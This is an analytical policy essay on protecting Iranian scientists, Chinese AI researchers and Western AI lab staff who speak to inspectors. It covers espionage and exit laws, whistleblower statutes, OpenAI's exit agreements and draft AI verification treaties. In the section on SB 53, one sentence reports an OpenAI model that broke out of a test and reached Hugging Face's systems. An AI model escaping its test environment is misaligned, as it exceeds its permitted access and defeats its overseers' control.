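Iran's penal code has long punished anyone who knowingly gives state secrets to unauthorised people, usually with one to ten years in prison. Courts could also impose death for broader offences such as "corruption on earth", the charge on which they convicted Farid. In October 2025 Iran adopted a harsher law that applies the death penalty to intelligence work for Israel, the United States or other states and groups that Iran classes as hostile, and allows the authorities to confiscate offenders' property. Iran had already hanged Vadi and sentenced Farid to death by then, so the new law mainly made an existing danger more explicit.

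On a plain reading of the law, a scientist who attends an IAEA interview with Iran's permission and stays within the permitted subjects commits no crime, because the IAEA is not a hostile state and an approved interview is hardly a secret contact. Iranian staff still meet inspectors. The IAEA inspected the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September 2026, and there are no reports that Iran prosecuted anyone for helping the inspectors.

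But permission has become harder to establish. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA on 25 June 2025, the day after the ceasefire, and the president brought the law into force on 2 July. The law makes resuming cooperation depend on the security of nuclear sites and scientists, and leaves the decision to the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body. An invitation from a laboratory director, or even from the Atomic Energy Organization, may therefore not be enough. Newsday reported that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA it would resume full safeguards when "legal and actual conditions" allowed.

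A prosecutor could also argue that talking to the IAEA is no different from talking to an enemy. As president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the Agency had given scientists' names to Israel, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. On 5 November 2026, Anadolu Agency's *İran* quoted Eslami as saying that Grossi had become part of the enemy and passed information to it. Eslami runs the Atomic Energy Organization, so his employees would have heard their own chief accuse the head of the IAEA of passing information to Israel and the United States. A court that accepted these claims could find that a scientist who told an inspector too much had knowingly informed a hostile state.

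American policy also lets prosecutors allege that a scientist spied for money. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran protested in a letter to the IAEA that stressed confidentiality. The reward may attract a few people with real secrets, but it also makes every scientist who has been alone with a foreigner easier to suspect, including those who revealed nothing.

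Scientists are therefore probably safe from prosecution only while relations hold, and only if they keep to approved questions and the official who gave them permission stays in favour. Private interviews are more dangerous because there is no witness.

### Hidden names and written permission

The two threats call for different protections. Keeping secret who works on what and whom inspectors want to meet makes it harder for a foreign service to choose targets. Written permission can help protect scientists from their own government by making it harder to call an interview treason. To be of much use, the permission would have to come from the Supreme National Security Council, state which subjects the scientist may discuss, and promise that no court will later punish the scientist for the conversation.

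Permission in that form puts the scientist's name on paper. The scientist needs a copy, the security service will keep one, and the IAEA may want one as evidence if Iran breaks its word. Each copy gives Israel another chance to learn the name. Iran cannot assume that its own files are safe, since Israeli agents stole the Amad archive and some scientists no longer trusted their bodyguards.

Whether written permission for an interview makes a scientist safer depends on who the scientist is. Suppose it cuts the risk of execution from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A junior technician of no interest to a foreign service gets the full benefit. A warhead specialist gets the same 1.5-point reduction, but if the document also raises her risk of assassination by 3 points, she is worse off with it. These figures are invented, but the direction is realistic, and a paper trail is most dangerous for the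 scientists inspectors most want to meet.

Iran could reduce the conflict by issuing a public order that, without naming anyone, allows any employee of a listed facility to answer inspectors' questions on listed subjects. An engineer who was later charged would only have to show that she worked there and kept to those subjects. She might still need proof of what she had said. The IAEA could keep a sealed record under a code number and release it only at her request, but a court that sits in secret could refuse to look at it.

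No such order would protect a scientist who reveals hidden weapons work, because a government hiding that work would not permit her to reveal it. She needs her government not to learn who spoke, and some proposals for AI laboratories have the same aim. If Iran must approve each interviewee by name, it starts with a short list of suspects. An order covering hundreds of employees could make her harder to identify, if many of them attended interviews. A foreign intelligence service looking at the same long interview schedule would also have little indication of which names mattered.

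## China, 2025–2026: travel controls on AI researchers and their families

In 2025 and 2026 China began to control foreign travel by its leading AI researchers, and then by some of their relatives. Its stated aim is to protect industrial and technological security. No inspectorate for AI exists, so China did not make these rules to obstruct inspectors. But anyone who wanted to interview a Chinese AI researcher abroad, or relocate one after an interview, would need the consent of the officials who apply the rules.

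### Controls known from press reports

Most public knowledge of these controls comes from news reports that rely on unnamed sources. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, theft of technology and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The authorities did not ban such visits. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same month that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports. Chinese state-owned companies have long held senior executives' passports, but the practice is unusual at a private firm.

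Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before the American company Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the start-up. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report. Neither had been charged with anything. On 27 April the agency announced an order to undo the sale (Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). By August Beijing planned to lift the travel ban, and Xiao had told his staff that he intended to return to Singapore soon (RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem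 a fundadores de empresa de IA*, also relaying the Financial Times).

The two men lived abroad, which protected them until they answered a summons. Officials apparently planned to let them go once the company had complied, which suggests that the ban was partly leverage. It may also simply have kept them available as witnesses during an investigation.

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials were choosing people based on their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. It was unclear how many people the requirement covered.

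Bloomberg reported in late September that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Officials had notified several people and planned to add more over time, but Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone already under travel controls. The requirement is not an outright ban, and the report does not mention parents or siblings.

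### What the published rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on leaving and entering the country that took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
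| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for illegally leaving or entering China | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | None stated |

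The third ground is the most relevant to AI researchers and the only one without a time limit. Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis, and of how to seek redress. It doesn't specify which remedies are available, and it lets the authority withhold the notice if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban based on technological security could easily qualify for that exception, so a researcher might not learn of the ban until they are at the airport.

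China's immigration administration says the regulation will not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business. In the state newspaper Global Times, an unnamed professor at a police university argues that the technology ground applies only if someone has broken a rule and the conduct may also endanger security (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). A Chinese law firm interprets the provision the same way in *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (Mondaq, 2026). The firm adds that officials may not bar people solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals.

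Critics object that the terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show the outside world how China used its "wide remit" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the rules violate the right to leave one's country, which a state may restrict only when necessary and proportionate. It also claims that Article 5 lets officials stop blacklisted foreigners from leaving, but its text is about refusing them documents or entry. Foreign inspectors would still have reason to worry, since China could keep them out by blacklisting them.

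The professor and the law firm are right about the wording of Article 4, but its conditions protect researchers less than they suggest. Article 12(5) of the older exit law, which Human Rights Watch quotes, already allows officials to stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving, even one who has broken no rule. Officials barred the Manus founders from leaving six months before the new regulation took effect. The approval requirement at private firms also predates the regulation, and it reportedly applies to people because of who they are, which the law firm says Article 4 does not permit. The published law therefore does not contain all the limits on researchers' travel.

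### Could an interview count as a technology export?

A researcher who answered inspectors' questions would probably have to describe unpublished work, and Chinese law might treat her answers as an export. The law firm advises technology companies to ask whether "oral communications" could transfer controlled technology across the border.

China may soon apply export controls to much more of what an AI researcher knows. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and the controls would not cover research already in the public domain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, for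 the most advanced models, they would cover source code, architecture and training methods. Inspectors checking a limit on AI development would want to discuss these subjects with researchers.

The list was still a draft on 1 December, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), but exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies. Registration applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it, putting it under foreign control, and anything else the ministry later specifies. An interview does not fit the first three categories, but the registration form also asks about exports made without a contract. The law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which activities had to be registered. If officials decided that an interview was an unregistered export, they could use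 the third ground in Article 4 to ban the researcher from travelling for as long as they liked. There are no reports of officials treating a conversation this way.

Secrecy law carries much heavier penalties. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside the country, in serious cases with up to life imprisonment. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers other documents and data that bear on national security. An international inspectorate is an outside organisation, so a researcher's safety would depend on proof that her government had authorised what she said, as in Russia and Iran. The State Secrets Law also requires people who handle state secrets to get approval before travelling abroad, so officials could restrict an AI researcher's travel by classifying her work.

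### What exit controls would do to an interview

An inspectorate could interview a Chinese researcher in China without exit permission, but would need it to interview her abroad or to relocate her if an interview put her in danger.

Applying for permission to travel would expose a researcher who planned to meet inspectors, because Article 3 requires travellers to give true reasons for their journey and lets officials demand documents and electronic data to check them. If she told the truth, the government would know before she left that she was going to talk to inspectors. If she said she was going on holiday and then met them, she would have given officials a reason to refuse her exit and, perhaps, to accuse her of something worse. An inspectorate that wrote her a letter of invitation would be responsible for its accuracy and would have to help officials verify it. An inspector in Baghdad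 allegedly offered Faleh Hamza medical treatment for his wife as a cover story, and such a story would be riskier in China.

After she came home, officials could also bar her from leaving China for up to three years under Article 4 if they decided that her interview was an illegal act abroad that endangered national interests.

Controls on relatives make relocation much easier to block. In the first section's example, an engineer's expected loss from speaking fell to 8 if she moved abroad with her household and had a new job, just below the value of 10 she placed on speaking. If officials let her leave but not her household, her expected loss rises to 0.4 × 80 = 32, and she stays silent. The government can therefore defeat the relocation offer by stopping only her husband and child from leaving.

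Separate travel approvals can keep a family from leaving together even if the state doesn't intend this. Suppose three members of a household apply separately and each has an 80 per cent chance of approval, an invented figure. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three can leave is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

As in Iraq and Iran, a refusal to let researchers or their families travel would be weak evidence of a forbidden project, because China was already restricting their travel when it had no AI treaty to break. Inspectors could learn something from a refusal only if a treaty had first made refusals rare.

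### What a treaty clause would have to say

The clause would have to bar parties from using their exit laws, passport rules, employer-held passports or unpublished approval lists against anyone the inspectorate wanted to interview. A general promise to respect the right to leave would not be enough, because human rights law allows states to restrict that right to protect national security. The clause should bind every party, since states other than China have similar powers. Global Times points out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security.

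Like the public order suggested for Iran, the permission would have to cover a whole category in advance, such as all technical staff at listed laboratories. Because Article 6 allows secret bans, the government should also confirm regularly that nobody in the category is under one. Everyone covered should hold their own passport.

China would reasonably want to keep the power to detain a researcher suspected of an ordinary crime. But if the exception covered any criminal investigation, officials could open one as soon as an inspector asked for a particular researcher. The clause could limit the exception to charges filed before the inspectorate's request and let an agreed judge or panel review the evidence. The judge or panel would need to rule by a short deadline, and China would breach the treaty if it still refused the request after that.

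The clause should define relatives, which the Security Council's resolution on Iraq did not do. It should cover at least a spouse or partner, children and both spouses' parents, and should put them on a single application with the researcher, so that officials cannot approve her and hold back her son. Moving relatives would often be more practical than it was in Iraq, because many Chinese researchers grew up under the one-child policy and have no siblings. If two only children marry and have one child, the household and all four grandparents come to seven people, compared with 39 in the invented Iraqi family. Some grandparents would refuse to go, so the clause should also forbid reprisals against those who stay.

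The safest order is for the household to leave the country before the researcher speaks to inspectors. A government can keep its border closed despite a treaty, and it has a strong reason to do so once it has heard damaging testimony. To avoid singling her out, the treaty could provide for all listed researchers to take their households abroad for a week each year, during which inspectors would interview only some of them. With 200 researchers and households of three, 600 people would travel each year. All 200 researchers would also have an annual chance to emigrate, which China's controls aim to prevent.

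Chinese negotiators could fairly object that American companies would use such a clause to recruit. This is probably the hardest obstacle, because relocating a witness for her safety also takes her knowledge to a rival. One compromise would be to settle relocated researchers in a third country and bar them from working for any foreign AI developer for, say, two years on full pay. AI techniques become outdated quickly, so a two-year delay would remove much of a researcher's value to a competitor. It would also interrupt her career, and some researchers would stay silent for that reason alone.

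The clause must also protect researchers who go home after an interview. It should bar the government from using the interview as grounds for a later exit ban or prosecution, and state that answers on agreed subjects are neither technology exports nor disclosures of state secrets. In return, the inspectorate would have to keep technical details confidential. Researchers who relocate need a different safeguard, because Beijing can summon people who live abroad, as it did the Manus founders when they were living in Singapore. These researchers should be able to refuse a summons without putting their relatives at risk, and the host country would have to let them stay if China cancelled their passports. Draft AI agreements that offer asylum could provide that right to stay.

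## United States and Europe: what AI lab employees can lose by speaking

AI researchers in the United States and Europe can usually travel without asking their government, unlike leading researchers in China. Most of them have reason to fear reprisal chiefly from their employer. A company can dismiss a researcher, withhold her shares, sue her over confidentiality or warn other companies about her. If she is a foreigner, she may also lose the right to stay in the country when she loses her job.

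### Shares, lawsuits and a small industry

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar stakes in the company. An employee earns these in instalments, often over four years, and normally loses any that have not yet "vested" when the job ends. As an invented example, suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million in shares over four years and dismisses her after 18 months. By then $1.5 million has vested, and she loses the other $2.5 million. The employment fund described earlier would pay her $900,000, little more than a third of what she lost in shares alone.

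Vested shares are safer than unvested ones, but staff at a private company can often sell them only when the company arranges or permits a sale. The company may therefore be able to put financial pressure on former employees for years after they leave.

A researcher who describes unpublished work to an inspector could also face a lawsuit. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An inspector from an international body is not one of those officials. The researcher might still win in court, but her former employer can afford a long case much more easily than she can.

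Exclusion from the industry is harder to document. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and many of their managers know one another, so they can shut someone out without a formal blacklist. A manager choosing between two good candidates can pick the one who has never spoken to inspectors, and the other is unlikely to learn why she was rejected.

### Sixty days to find another sponsor

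Many foreign specialists in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which depends on a job with a particular employer. An H-1B worker who is dismissed or resigns has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The period is shorter if her authorised stay ends sooner, according to The National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants*. The same period applies to her spouse and children if their status depends on hers.

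The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or cancel the 60-day grace period in an individual case, and the grace period does not itself allow the person to work. Shen (2026) explains both limits in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

On 11 September 2026 DHS proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period. Workers would lose their status the day after their jobs ended, according to El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S. would have to leave sooner*, and some would become immediately removable, according to de Guzman's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (2026). The public could comment until 10 November. DHS had not issued a final rule when El Cronista published its article after that date, and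 the grace period remains in force until DHS issues one.

DHS counted 328,758 workers in the affected visa categories who lost a job or changed employers between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. Of these, 5.77 per cent, about 19,000, had a new employer's petition on file, according to ETV Bharat's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026). This low figure probably doesn't measure workers' chances of finding another sponsor. People who change employers voluntarily normally need a new petition too, so DHS must have been counting something narrower than everyone who found work.

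Under the proposal, a dismissed researcher would have to leave the United States, but she could apply at a consulate to return if another American employer offered her a job. A Chinese citizen who went home to wait might need her government's approval to leave China again.

An employer doesn't have to mention the visa to benefit from this pressure. Two colleagues may be equally likely to be fired for the same interview, but the one on a visa has more to lose, because her husband's job and her children's school are also at stake.

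### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, which most people would regard as pay they had earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for stronger protections. Kokotajlo said at the time that this was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

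The threat was powerful even though OpenAI said it had never carried it out. A person who refuses to sign identifies himself, so he cannot hide among his colleagues. Someone who thought there was an even chance of losing $2 million faced an expected loss of $1 million if he kept the right to criticise the company later. The secrecy term made it hard to find out what had happened to others who refused.

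OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement term, and Kokotajlo kept his equity and remained free to speak.

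His case shows that publicity can defeat a threat of this kind, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a less visible employee. His career also continued. He went on to lead a group that publishes AI forecasts, which doesn't require a job at an AI company. An engineer who specializes in training very large models would find it harder to continue that work outside one.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI has since published an internal policy for raising concerns, but such a policy binds only the company that adopts it, and the company can usually change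 it. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, still cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements when he argued for a federal law (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

A dispute in January 2026 shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but a company may also have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained, and outsiders cannot tell from the public record why she was fired. Her colleagues have to decide what to say without knowing the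 reason either.

### Three laws, one of them still a bill

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, has protected some AI company staff since January 2026. In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create one.

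| | SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses, violations of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
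| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| Remedy | A civil suit, including temporary court orders, with lawyers' fees for a successful employee | National remedies, which must include interim relief and compensation | A Labor Department complaint and federal suit; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

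SB 53 covers the fewest people. A safety team member probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computing cluster may not, even though she would know about an undeclared training run. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

The danger also has to be very large. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They point out that the federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard is lower and has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this might reasonably have expected a serious intrusion but not 50 casualties. Under SB 53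 she would then have had to show that she was reporting a breach of the act, while the federal bill would have given her a much better claim.

The EU directive covers many more people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, and it expressly treats blacklisting as retaliation. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and it excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. An employee who revealed a secret project of either kind might be reporting something that the AI Act does not forbid. The directive also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, since Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

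Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). At the beginning of December Congress had not settled the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the protections do not become law through either bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

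Federal law could also weaken California's. A draft House bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft has its own whistleblower provisions. One of the two people who wrote it has since been reworking a related bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

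The federal bill addresses the OpenAI problem most directly. Employees would not be able to sign away its protections in an employment agreement or through mandatory arbitration, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. The EU directive also forbids waivers. A company might still put an unenforceable clause in a contract, and an employee without a lawyer might obey it.

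### Would answering an inspector count?

All three lists of recipients leave out an international inspectorate. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary of the federal bill, lists only Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's boss. An employee could give the same information to the Justice Department and claim protection for that report. But if her government was helping the company evade an international agreement, she would be alerting a participant in the evasion.

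Adding the inspectorate to each list would solve only part of the problem, because these laws protect people who report a danger or a violation. Suppose an inspector asks an engineer how many chips her team used in March. She answers truthfully, not knowing that her figure contradicts the company's declaration. Her employer works out who supplied the figure and dismisses her. Her claim to protection would be weak, because she did not think there was any danger or violation to report. A colleague who told the inspector that everything was in order would have an even weaker claim, though the company might suspect him just as much.

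American discrimination law offers a partial precedent. In *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009), an employee had described sexual harassment when her employer questioned her during an internal investigation. A lower court denied her protection because she had not complained on her own initiative, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that answering a question could count as opposing discrimination. If courts read AI laws the same way, the precedent would help interviewees who reveal misconduct when asked, but not those who have no misconduct to reveal.

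A law to protect employees who are interviewed by inspectors would have to forbid reprisals against anyone who attends an interview, whatever they say. An employee would then need to prove only that she attended and that the company harmed her because of it. As with the job guarantee, the inspectors would have to choose whom to see.

### How often retaliation claims succeed

Evidence from other industries is discouraging. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the identified employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These were the employees' own allegations about unusually prominent cases, so the rate for ordinary complaints may be much lower.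 People who testify privately might also do better than those named in the press.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions on employees' claims from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to an administrative judge.

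Some of these claims were surely weak, and employers may have settled the strongest ones before a decision. But Moberly also found that officials read the law's coverage narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof in ways that hurt employees. A researcher who spoke to an inspector whom no statute mentions could easily lose under such a narrow reading.

The low success rate also limits how much the law deters employers. Suppose a dismissed researcher who earned $300,000 a year spends two years out of work. Double back pay would be $1.2 million, but if she has a 6.5 per cent chance of winning, the company's expected payment is about $78,000, a small sum for a large AI company. If her chance were 50 per cent, the expected payment would be $600,000. Shifting the burden of proof to the employer could therefore matter more than doubling the award. Under the EU directive, once an employee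 shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, courts presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

Win rates don't measure how many reprisals the law prevented, because when a manager takes a lawyer's advice not to retaliate, there is no case to count. The Sarbanes-Oxley figures are also old, from years when officials were still learning to apply the statute.

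An employee can win her case too late for it to help her. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she may go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided her claim within 180 days, but an H-1B worker who loses her job has only 60 days to find a new sponsor. She could win reinstatement after she had left the country. A researcher with secure residence can wait for a judgment, but after two years away from the most advanced models her knowledge may be out of date, and her old colleagues may not want to work with her. Interim relief, such as a court order that keeps her employed while the case continues, would protect either employee better than a larger award at the end. The H-1B worker would still need to get it before her visa deadline, and both would need a claim that the law recognises.

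## Draft AI agreements: protections for staff who talk to inspectors

American and European whistleblower laws do not mention international AI inspectors, who do not yet exist. No agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 gives foreign inspectors a right to interview a company's AI staff. Several proposals would create that right, but they differ in how well they would protect the staff interviewed.

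### What governments and companies have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government's wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions inspections or interviews. The incident channel was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

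Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in China and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes, so they are unlikely to agree on inspections soon.

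The closest existing practice is voluntary and private. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, may talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

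Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Independent evidence could protect an employee, because it lets Apollo support a finding without pointing to her. Asking OpenAI for an attestation tells the company what somebody said, which could expose her.

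### What the proposals offer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both interviews in neutral places and whistleblower programmes backed by asylum as feasible within a year, because they have precedents and need no new technology. But it assumes that governments already have the political will. They could rent a neutral building within weeks, whereas changing asylum, secrecy and treason laws could take years.

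Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also propose legal support, job protection and international cooperation on whistleblowers who cross borders in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They warn that a government could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting inspectors. Regular in-person interviews would help because employees would not have to initiate contact.

Scher suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family. He also proposes that companies regularly submit statements that no banned research is under way or planned, each signed by at least five employees from different divisions. This takes little effort, but an employee who refuses to sign a false statement identifies herself at once, much as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Inspectors could reduce the problem by asking every signatory in private whether the statement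 was true.

| Proposal | How staff reach inspectors | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Interviews in neutral places; reporting channels that resist surveillance | Safety guarantees; asylum for whistleblowers | Few details of who provides the guarantees |
| Wasil and colleagues | Regular interviews; anonymous channels | Legal support and job protection | A state can keep a project small and secret |
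| Baker and colleagues | Routine visits to a secured building | Confidentiality, with asylum as an option | Loyal staff may all lie |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Interviews, resident auditors and reporting channels | Ban on reprisals; asylum and safe-conduct papers | Covers people who report violations, not all interviewees |

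### Articles IX and X of the superintelligence draft

The most detailed legal protections are in Article X of the draft agreement on superintelligence. It covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation or another activity that seriously risks human extinction. Employees, suppliers and public officials qualify, as do relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the disclosure.

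Governments would have to prevent threats, violence, imprisonment, prosecution, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement, as well as dismissal and the other workplace reprisals described earlier. They would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity without authorization would violate the agreement.

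An ordinary interviewee would get much less protection. Like the whistleblower statutes, Article X protects only people who report something. It should therefore also cover everyone who attends an interview, and anyone whom a government or employer wrongly believes attended one.

Article IX, which covers interviews, also allows a researcher's home state to oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". The concern is reasonable, since the United States and China would conduct the interviews and either might use them to recruit people or collect trade secrets. But the overseer would also be a government minder, whose presence could endanger the researcher. A lawyer she chose could guard against misconduct with less danger to her, provided that the lawyer's licence and safety did not depend on the researcher's government.

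Confidentiality is a larger problem. Under Article X, the agreement's technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but another paragraph requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese project, the Chinese government would therefore receive the report, and an American engineer would have the same problem with the US government. A lawyer could argue that the specific duty to protect identities overrides the general duty to share information, but deleting a name does little when the content of the report shows who could have written it. The agreement needs an explicit exception that lets a small office inside the inspectorate keep the raw reports and pass on only its conclusions.

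The procedure for inspecting a suspected site creates a similar danger. It requires consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. If either government is the suspect, it can demand to see the evidence before it votes and then veto the inspection, in which case the source would have taken the risk for nothing.

The people who know most about a banned project may also have broken the law by working on it. The draft requires states to penalise banned research, and Scher expects that penalties could include prison. A government could therefore punish an engineer for talking to inspectors by prosecuting her for her past work, while claiming to enforce the agreement. She would need immunity for the work she reveals, perhaps with an exception for those who ordered the project.

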